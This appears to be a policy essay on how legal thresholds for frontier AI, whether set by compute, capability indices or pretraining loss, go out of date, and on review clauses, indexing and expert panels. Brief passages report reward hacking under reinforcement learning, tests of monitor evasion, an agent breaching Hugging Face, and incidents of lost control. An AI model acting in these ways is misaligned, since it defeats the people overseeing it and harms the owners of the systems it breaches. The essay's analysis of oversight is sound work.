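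Capability scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a width of almost 7 points, or half a year of progress at the frontier. This uncertainty can be roughly converted into compute. Frontier progress is about 14 index points a year, which Epoch AI puts at about 0.6 units on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, so one unit is worth about 23 points. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is about 9 points. An uncertainty of 7 points is therefore equivalent to a factor of five or six in compute. The conversion is loose because the two rates of progress come from different periods, but a developer knows its own training compute far more precisely than to within a factor of five.

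The index calculates all its scores together, so adding a new benchmark can shift the scores of old models. A law would have to name a version of the index, and someone would have to maintain it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper problem that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps. This matters little for a fixed threshold, which only requires knowing which models score higher than others. It matters more for a rule such as "14 points below the best", because a 14-point gap near the top of the scale may not represent the same difference in capability as a 14-point gap lower down.

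A general index may also miss the danger a law addresses. A model that specialises in biology, for example, could have an unremarkable overall score. An index could therefore replace compute as a first filter more easily than it could replace tests for particular dangers.

### The dispute over pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a measure with no exam questions at all. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, averages a model's errors in predicting text it has not seen:

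L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. On the data OpenAI uses, its own codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of 37%. A newer model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%, began solving open problems in mathematics.

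Pachocki mainly argues that this measure stays useful as models improve. The benchmarks of GPT-2's day were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, while loss still tracked progress. Loss could also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects new ones to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, using loss and other measurements, and stay above it until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a stated milestone. The threshold would then move when safety research advanced, regardless of the date.

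Developers could reach such a limit soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

Kaplan replied on December 4, agreeing that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection was to using it as the basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. According to ITHome, he set the losses that OpenAI had published beside the models' scores on Anthropic's capabilities index:

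| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical loss, but their scores are ten points apart, which is equal to eight to nine months of progress at the frontier.

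Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss, so the disagreement is about how much that matters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. A limit on loss alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, though it would capture more of the progress since then.

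A common limit also needs common data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan said the two companies' curves can't be compared by height because each company uses its own text and units. A limit of 0.70 therefore can't yet be applied to Anthropic. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily supply a shared dataset, but they worry more about cheating. For example, a developer could build a capable model that never produced the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing Z, so its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

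Larsen and colleagues also expect developers to keep finding better training methods while a limit is in place. If the limit were later relaxed, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump. They still support the proposal because even a temporary limit provides more time, and developers could improve a flawed standard once it existed.

Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine an index of capability after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. This mixture is harder to game than one number, but it is also harder to write into law because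 someone has to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

### What experts want from thresholds

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, invited a wider group of 379 experts to take a survey. Most of those invited came from the OECD's network of AI advisers, and 166 took part. The survey had 98 statements under 13 questions, covering what thresholds should measure, who should set them, who should check them and what should happen when a model crosses one. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

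| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Training compute should identify models for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
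| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Schuett and colleagues use "future-proof" to mean frequently updated. If survey participants read it that way, regular revision was among their most popular ideas, but some may have taken it to mean that a threshold lasts without changes.

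Participants preferred capability thresholds (mean 1.13) to compute thresholds (0.28), but they doubted the tests that capability thresholds depend on. They agreed that scenarios of harm should inform these thresholds (1.05) and that the lack of agreed scenarios was an obstacle (1.06). Private-sector participants were less worried about the tests (0.67) than everyone else (1.46). They also slightly opposed using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else favored it (0.79).

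Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were. They also ran the survey just as the first reasoning models appeared, so it can't reflect what testers have since learned about large token budgets.

### How companies change their own thresholds

Participants least liked having companies set thresholds alone, which is close to how company frameworks work. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI also committed to reviewing the framework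 at least once a year.

A company can weaken a threshold without changing its wording by changing what it commits to do when a model crosses it. Schuett and colleagues note that the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained some commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

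Anthropic's other reason was that models had come close to some thresholds and tests could not show whether they had crossed them. In biology, models did too well on quick tests for the company to argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. Under version 3, the company publishes regular risk reports that give its overall judgement and the evidence for it.

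These are real difficulties, but the change also gives the company more room to decide in its own favour. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepted Anthropic's decision to release that model under its existing level of safeguards, but argued that the process behind the decision was breaking down and not on track to give reliable answers for a stronger model.

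Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, the company may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. The company argues that its own restraint does little good once the danger exists elsewhere. But the least careful developer can then lower the standard for the others.

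A recent dispute at Anthropic shows that applying a threshold can take considerable judgement even when its wording hasn't changed. One of the company's thresholds is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR said Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, after METR investigated how much Claude was speeding up work at the company. METR estimated that the pace had doubled relative to March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. Whether that is dramatic depends on the true figure within the interval and on which earlier period counts as normal.

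## What a two-year review can and cannot catch

Compute thresholds lose coverage as training methods improve, and capability thresholds rely on tests that become too easy for newer models. Several legislators have responded with a duty to review thresholds at least once every two years. There is a precedent in US law, which requires the same for the select agent list of dangerous pathogens. But a known pathogen is about as dangerous after two years, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls 36-fold in that time, by Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

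### From review to regulation

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, starts with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Section 3(f) would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review that threshold at least every two years, along with the revenue and spending amounts that place developers in the two higher tiers. The Under Secretary would decide whether an increase is warranted and post the decision and its basis on a Commerce Department website. The bill as introduced requires this even when nothing changes, so Congress and the public would see the reasons for keeping the existing numbers.

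The bill also directs the Under Secretary to choose, for each threshold, the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, changes in the cost of developing models, inflation, and the likely effect on regulated companies.

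Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Cheaper hardware brings smaller organizations above it, which is a reason to raise it if their models pose little danger. Inflation affects only the dollar thresholds, and it works slowly. At 3% a year, a $50 million threshold would have to rise to about $53 million after two years to keep its value. A review every two years is frequent enough to correct for inflation, but the compute threshold is reviewed on the same schedule even though algorithms and hardware change faster.

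If the Under Secretary wants an increase, the department must issue a regulation through notice-and-comment rulemaking, the general federal procedure. It publishes a proposal, anyone may send written comments, and officials consider them before publishing a final rule. The bill sets no deadline for this process. The new number takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published, and it applies only to obligations that arise on or after its effective date. A developer that had failed to report an incident before the change would still be in breach afterwards.

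The 180-day delay makes little sense for a power that can only relax the rules. Developers need notice of new duties so they can hire staff and write procedures, but delaying the removal of duties would only make them comply for another six months.

Other parts of the bill run on shorter cycles. A developer's tier depends on its revenue and spending as of the first day of each month. Every year, the Under Secretary would have to review the regulations on what safety frameworks must contain, but officials would review which models need a framework only every two years.

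The review would also have less evidence about models below the threshold. Developers would have to publish reports on models above it and notify the government of serious incidents involving them, but models below it would be exempt, however capable they were. An official would need to know about those capable models to see that the threshold was too high. Kaplan's disclosure about the training compute of Anthropic's models helps, but it was voluntary. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, notes that members of the public could also submit incident reports through the bill's confidential channel, which might bring in some cases from below the threshold.

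The same essay raises a more basic doubt about whether the office could do the work. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the bill appropriates no money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill never mentions CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing center for AI standards and testing. According to the essay, CAISI is unlikely to function well in the near future, but a new office would probably not be an improvement. The new office would also have to write three other sets of regulations within 180 days of enactment. A threshold review could easily become a short notice that no increase is warranted.

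### A threshold that can only rise

Suppose the first review finds that models trained with 10^25 FLOP now present catastrophic risk. Meeting the bill's stated aim would require a threshold at or below that level. But the Under Secretary may only increase the threshold, and the review only requires a decision on whether an increase is warranted. Since an increase would leave out even more of the dangerous models, the Under Secretary would decide against one and publish the reasons, and the threshold would stay at 10^26.

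The published reasons could still be useful because they would give Congress an official finding that the law was missing dangerous models, which it lacks now. Congress would then need to pass another law.

An increase might also be hard to reverse. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and later regretted it, the bill would give no express power to lower it again. The department could argue that an agency may repeal its own regulation and so restore the original 10^26, but a developer might well challenge that in court.

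If the threshold is too high, the bill misses some models even at the companies it covers. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained any model above the threshold, but its safety framework and the reports it publishes on release have to cover only its frontier models. A company in Anthropic's position could therefore be regulated as a frontier developer yet not have to publish a report for most of the models it released in 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary also could not use that power on an equally dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

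There is still a reasonable case for the rule. The lowest tier has no revenue test, so any organization that trains a model above 10^26 would have to file reports or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Chips are getting cheaper, and Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above 10^26 to more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Some will be unremarkable models from developers with small budgets. An official who can raise the threshold can exempt these developers without waiting for Congress.

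A developer planning a training run below 10^26 would also have legal certainty, knowing that only Congress could extend the law to it. Another argument is democratic: imposing duties on new companies is a bigger decision than lifting them, and elected legislators should make it. The sponsors' public remarks fit this view, although the remarks were about the bill as a whole. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Rep. Jay Obernolte on giving developers "clear rules of the road" and Rep. Scott Franklin on not regulating every developer in the same way.

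These arguments are better reasons to limit a power to lower the threshold than to withhold it. The dollar tests already protect small developers from the heavier duties. If the compute threshold fell to 10^25, a startup that crossed it would have to provide transparency and incident reports, but it would not need a framework or audit until it had spent $1 billion on AI within three years. The 180-day delay and the rule against backdating would give developers warning. Congress could also bar the Under Secretary from going below a set minimum, such as 10^25, so that developers could plan around a known range.

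*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recommends that the sponsors reverse the power so that the Under Secretary could lower the compute threshold but not raise it. That would address efficiency gains, but the Under Secretary could no longer ease the burden on developers of harmless models, whose numbers are growing. Letting the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction would address both problems but would bring more lobbying over each review.

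### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By early December it had been in committee for more than four months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it roughly halves in that time.

The bill's content is also changing. Trahan, its Democratic co-author, released a revised summary on November 19. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. It would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan's version may do better in the Congress that meets in January. A bill that has not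 passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

Neither Lau and colleagues nor Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) mentions a change to the threshold clause, though Trahan had not yet released the full text. The new version would reportedly no longer displace state laws that are more protective. California could then presumably keep its own threshold and lower it if the federal number went out of date, but companies would have to follow two sets of rules.

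### Recommendations without a power to act

A review can also end in advice to a legislature. Under the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a Senate bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have recommended changes to Congress at the same two-year interval. The recommendations had to be based on models' ability to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The Secretary could have recommended lowering the numerical threshold or replacing it with a capability test, but neither change would have taken effect until Congress passed a law.

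The Senate bill would have given the reviewers better evidence and a stronger office. Its new AI Safety Review Office would have designed a standard evaluation, including a baseline for what a person could do without the model's help. Developers would have run the evaluation before deployment and sent the office the results. After a few years, the office would have had comparable test data on every covered model, though again none on models below the threshold. Its head would have needed Senate confirmation, and its staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The bill also defined a covered data center by a computing speed of 10^20 operations per second, but the drafters overlooked that figure and did not require its review.

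This was never tested. Senator Mitt Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and the Emerging Technology Observatory now lists it as defunct.

California's SB 53 has the shortest review interval of the three, requiring the state's Department of Technology to make recommendations every year. The first recommendations are expected by January 2027 and will be the first official review of a 10^26 threshold since Kaplan disclosed that frontier models were below it.

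| | FRONTIER Act | 2024 Senate bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review interval | at most two years | at most two years | one year |
| Reviewer | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce | California Department of Technology |
| Result of a review | published decision, possibly a regulation | recommendations to Congress | recommendations to the legislature |
| Who can raise the number | Under Secretary, or Congress | Congress | legislature |
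| Who can lower the number | Congress | Congress | legislature |

Reviewers can usefully examine more than the main number. According to the definitions on Counsel Stack, whether a developer is "large" under SB 53 depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with rich investors and no sales is therefore not large, however much it spends on training. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the June 2026 discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, had a similar gap. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the draft's test as annual revenue of at least $500 million for a company that had trained a frontier model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that its author had criticized this gap, and that the July bill closed it by removing the revenue test from the lowest tier and adding a spending test above that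 tier.

That correction took seven weeks. The people in charge can find a defect and draft a repair quickly when they want to. Most of the delay in updating a threshold comes from waiting for the review and then completing the procedure.

### How the delays add up

The FRONTIER Act's timetable can serve as a test of how far a number could drift, if one assumes that the Under Secretary were free to lower it. The first review may come as late as two years after enactment. Rulemaking has no set length, so suppose it takes a year. The waiting period adds 180 days, or about half a year. The original number then stays in force for

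2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 years.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, after t years the threshold is too high by a factor of g^t. The table shows this error for g = 3 and g = 6.

| Point in the process | Years since enactment | Error at g = 3 | Error at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review finished | 2 | 9 | 36 |
| Final rule published | 3 | 27 | 216 |
| New number takes effect | 3.5 | 47 | about 530 |

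At g = 6, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at enactment would take about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the time the new threshold applied. Even at g = 3, it would take about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's present threshold.

The error would be large even if rulemaking took less than the assumed year. The FRONTIER Act gives the same office 180 days for its other main regulations. If a threshold rule took only that long, the total would be about three years, and the error would still be a factor of 27 or 216.

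One can turn the calculation around and ask how often reviews would have to happen. Suppose legislators will tolerate a number that is too high by up to a factor of ten. Let I be the interval between reviews, and keep the 1.5 years for rulemaking and waiting. Then

g^(I + 1.5) ≤ 10, so I ≤ (ln 10 / ln g) − 1.5.

At g = 3, the longest interval is about 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6 years, or seven months. At g = 6, the formula gives 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2 years, so no review interval works, because the error exceeds tenfold before officials complete the procedure. With two-year reviews, the error stays within tenfold only if efficiency improves by a factor of less than about 1.9 a year. That rate is within Ho and colleagues' very wide range but far below their central estimate.

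In later rounds, with reviews every two years, each number is in force for two years instead of 3.5. But the evidence behind it is already 1.5 years old on the first day and 3.5 years old on the last. At g = 6, a number that was right at the time of the review would be about 15 times too high when it took effect. Officials can use newer evidence from the comments, but a final rule that departs too far from the proposal may require another round of comment.

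Officials could also set the number for future conditions. If it will apply from 1.5 to 3.5 years after the review, they could set it for the midpoint, 2.5 years out. If their forecast of g is correct, the number starts too low by one year's progress and ends too high by the same amount, a factor of three or six in each direction, which is much smaller than 530. The errors are larger if the forecast is wrong. If officials assume threefold annual progress and get sixfold, the number ends up 34 times too high. If they assume sixfold and get threefold, it starts out 17 times too low and covers many models that the legislators never meant to include.

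A fixed review schedule copes especially poorly with sudden changes. By Cotra and Denain's figures, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. Officials who finished a review in January 2026 would have projected a fall of 0.044 over the two years before their next one, but at the new rate the fall would be about 0.31. A biennial schedule would not have triggered an earlier review, though the FRONTIER Act would have allowed one, because it requires reviews "not less frequently than" every two years.

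### Reviews after an event

A law could instead require a review whenever an event suggests that the threshold is wrong, such as a serious incident involving a model below the threshold or a test in which such a model matches the regulated ones. The FRONTIER Act uses this idea for the organizations that would verify the largest developers' safety measures, but not for its own thresholds. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organization's license after finding that changes in technology had made its methods obsolete.

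An event trigger shortens only the first part of the delay. If officials notice an event within about five weeks and then need the same 1.5 years, the total is 1.6 years. The error falls from 47 to about 6 at g = 3, and from 530 to about 18 at g = 6, which still misses the tenfold target. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the threshold was right until the event. Gradual drift may cause no event until someone suffers harm.

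A trigger can also be worded so that it excludes the case that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. A duty to review a threshold is less drastic than a shutdown order, so legislators could define its triggers more loosely. A false alarm would mainly take up some weeks of officials' time, though repeated alarms could also leave developers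 unsure which threshold to plan for.

### Thresholds that move automatically

Indexing updates a threshold by a formula written into the law, so no one has to decide on each change. Many laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation this way, which works because a statistical agency publishes an accepted measure of prices.

The AI Kill Switch Act would in effect index its cut-off to the price of computing. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, that buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If prices halved, it would buy about 2.9 × 10^26, so the equivalent compute threshold would double without any vote or rulemaking. This keeps the law aimed at big spenders and spares small developers as hardware improves. But efficient models would fall below this rising threshold even faster than they fall below a fixed compute threshold.

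An index that tracks efficiency gains has to lower the compute threshold over time. A law could, for example, divide the threshold by three every year. If efficiency actually improved threefold a year, this schedule would be exactly right. If it improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be too high by a factor of 2^3.5, or about 11, after 3.5 years, compared with about 530 without indexing. A legislature with only a rough estimate of the yearly gain would therefore do much better with a cautious schedule than with none.

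The drawback of a falling threshold is that it regulates a growing number of models. A threshold of 10^26 at the end of 2026 would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 by the end of 2028. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, the number of models above it would rise from 24 to roughly 165. A law meant only for the leading developers would have to pair the compute threshold with a financial test.

A formula could instead use the rate of progress measured each year, which would avoid a fixed guess. But no agency publishes an accepted figure for algorithmic efficiency, and developers with money at stake would dispute every update. A fixed schedule would give them less to dispute, although someone would still have to correct it when its forecast proved wrong.

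### Numbers that expire

A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The draft Great American AI Act had one for its ban on state laws about AI development, but not for the federal threshold. After three years, states would have regained their powers unless Congress extended the ban. The clause would have given supporters of a single national rulebook a reason to return to Congress and negotiate.

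Three years is still a long time at the current pace. A compute threshold that lasted that long would be 27 times too high at expiry if progress were threefold a year, and 216 times too high if it were sixfold. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to the three-year provision at a panel on December 1, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that the provision could stop states from responding to new risks.

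If a threshold expires and the duties tied to it lapse too, opponents of regulation can win by preventing a vote. If the duties instead extend to every model, the regulator has to deal with thousands of harmless models and Congress has to act in a hurry. A safer design would name a fallback in advance. For example, the law might lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 after 18 months unless the legislature chooses another figure. Companies that want a higher threshold would then have to persuade legislators to act, and if the legislature did nothing, the threshold would still fall to account for efficiency gains.

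## What expert panels contribute and what they need

A fallback clause can determine when a threshold changes, but someone still has to work out the new number. That requires knowing how much compute a dangerous ability now takes, and AI companies hold much of the evidence. Officials and legislators can ask a panel of experts for help. The panel's usefulness depends largely on what evidence its members can see and who may disregard their advice.

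### Advising, recommending and deciding

A panel can have one of three roles in setting a limit.

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Who may ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | questions from officials, research, sometimes confidential data | a report or opinion | the officials or legislators who receive it |
| Recommends before a vote | a proposed change and the evidence for it | a recommendation, without which no vote can take place | the voting members may reject it, but cannot act without one |
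| Decides | a goal from the legislature, and evidence | the new limit | nobody, unless a court or the legislature overturns it |

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances has assessment panels that advise governments. Under the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, a committee has to recommend a chemical before governments can decide to list it. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee makes decisions itself. The government sets an inflation target, and the committee's nine members vote on the interest rate they think will meet it. The EU, California and South Korea leave their AI thresholds to legislators or officials.

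A government loses little by ignoring an advisory panel, unless the law makes it publish a reply. Requiring the panel's recommendation before a vote gives the panel more influence, but also lets it block changes. If the panel splits or can't get the evidence it needs, no vote takes place and the old threshold stays in force. Letting the panel set the threshold itself avoids both problems, but means that unelected members impose legal duties on companies.

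### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

The European Commission appoints up to 60 panel members for renewable two-year terms after an open call. If suitable people apply, it must include between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. One from each country would fill half the seats. These countries must also supply at least four fifths of the members, which leaves at most 12 seats for people from elsewhere. The Commission's published list includes 11 such members, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work in academia.

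During their terms, members can't work for a company that provides AI models or systems, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest, which must also cover relevant circumstances of close relatives.

These rules protect panel members from companies better than from the Commission. The Commission chooses the members, appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members may investigate a model on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

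The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. It can issue one when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. The developer would then have to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

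An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, unless the panel's rules treat silence as consent. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model, seek safeguards from the developer or close the alert without acting. The two weeks start only once the alert is complete, and the AI Office can delay the start by asking for more information. The European Commission's regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents, but not when it closes an alert.

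The panel may also struggle to get evidence for an alert. A request for company documents needs the support of a third of the members (20 on a full panel), and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the panel gets the documents, only the member leading the task and the contributors, normally two, may read them. An alert that relied on the documents would need votes from at least 28 members who had not read them.

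In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its own full investigative powers began in August 2026, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the members until June 1, 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for about ten of those twelve months.

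On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and whether people can still monitor advanced models. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on November 5, mentions this meeting but no alert. The panel may have issued one confidentially, since it does not have to publish opinions that would reveal trade secrets.

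Each alert concerns one model. The panel can also advise the AI Office on how to classify models in general, but the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, and the implementing regulation gives the panel no formal role in that decision.

### Panels with other tasks

The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives also provides for expert panels, each covering one or more specific catastrophic risks. The panels would help the Under Secretary of Commerce decide which outside organizations may verify the largest developers' safety measures. The bill's clause on updating thresholds does not mention any panel.

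This is a missed opportunity, because the two jobs need much of the same knowledge. Experts who can judge whether an auditor's methods have become obsolete could also help judge whether the 10^26 FLOP threshold has. Congress could add this question to the panels' work and have the Under Secretary publish the panels' answer with each threshold review.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a panel with a broader subject and less power, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that draws together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The General Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe how quickly training methods are improving, but it does not set a threshold or tell governments where to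 put one. Its reports could still help countries that have no testing institute of their own, but governments that rely on the same report will also share its mistakes.

### When more experts help

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for asking many people in 1785. Suppose 15 experts have to say whether a threshold is too high. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is right if at least 8 of them are:

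P = Σ C(15, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(15−k), for k from 8 to 15

If 15 experts judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 95% of the time. With 60 such experts, the figure would be above 99%.

A panel that requires two thirds, or 10 votes, reaches a correct verdict about 72% of the time, a wrong one only 0.4% of the time, and no verdict in the other 27% of cases. The stricter rule is a good choice if having no verdict does little harm, but a poor one if it leaves an outdated threshold in force.

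The benefits of an expert panel depend on its members making independent errors, and on AI they often can't because they rely on the same evidence. Experts estimating how fast training methods improve will probably read Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate depends heavily on twelve models from one company. If those models were unusual, everyone who relies on the estimate will make the same mistake.

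To see how much this matters, suppose all 15 experts use the same data, which are sound 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. Each expert is right with probability 0.8 when the data are sound and 0.3 when they are misleading. Overall, each is still right

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of the time,

so the individual track records look the same as before. The panel does much worse:

| Result for 15 experts, each right 70% of the time | Independent errors | Shared data |
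|---|---|---|
| A majority is right | 95% | 81% |
| At least two thirds are right | 72% | 75% |
| At least two thirds are wrong | 0.4% | 14% |
| Neither side has two thirds | 27% | 10% |

When panel members share the same data, enlarging the panel to 60 does not help, because a majority is then right about 80% of the time, which is how often the data are sound. The two-thirds rule almost never produced a wrong verdict when errors were independent, but with shared data it does so about one time in seven, so a large majority may only mean that the members read the same paper.

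The same problem arises when experts estimate a number, such as the yearly gain in efficiency. If their errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, 15 experts are worth 15/8, or fewer than two independent experts. Sixty experts are also worth slightly fewer than two.

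Most experts on a panel can also be wrong in the same direction. If each of the 15 is right only 40% of the time, a majority is right just 21% of the time, and adding members makes the panel worse. This can happen in fast-moving fields when people base their forecasts on a period when progress was slower. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's estimate was about 2 times.

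A panel can reduce copying among its members by collecting each answer privately before any discussion, but this doesn't fix bad data. A second source of evidence, such as company training records to compare with outside tests, usually helps more than adding a dozen members.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Company records are hard to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows unusually clearly what outsiders can learn from these records and how much they can tell the public. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic invited METR to review internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October.

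According to its summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, staff surveys and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics.

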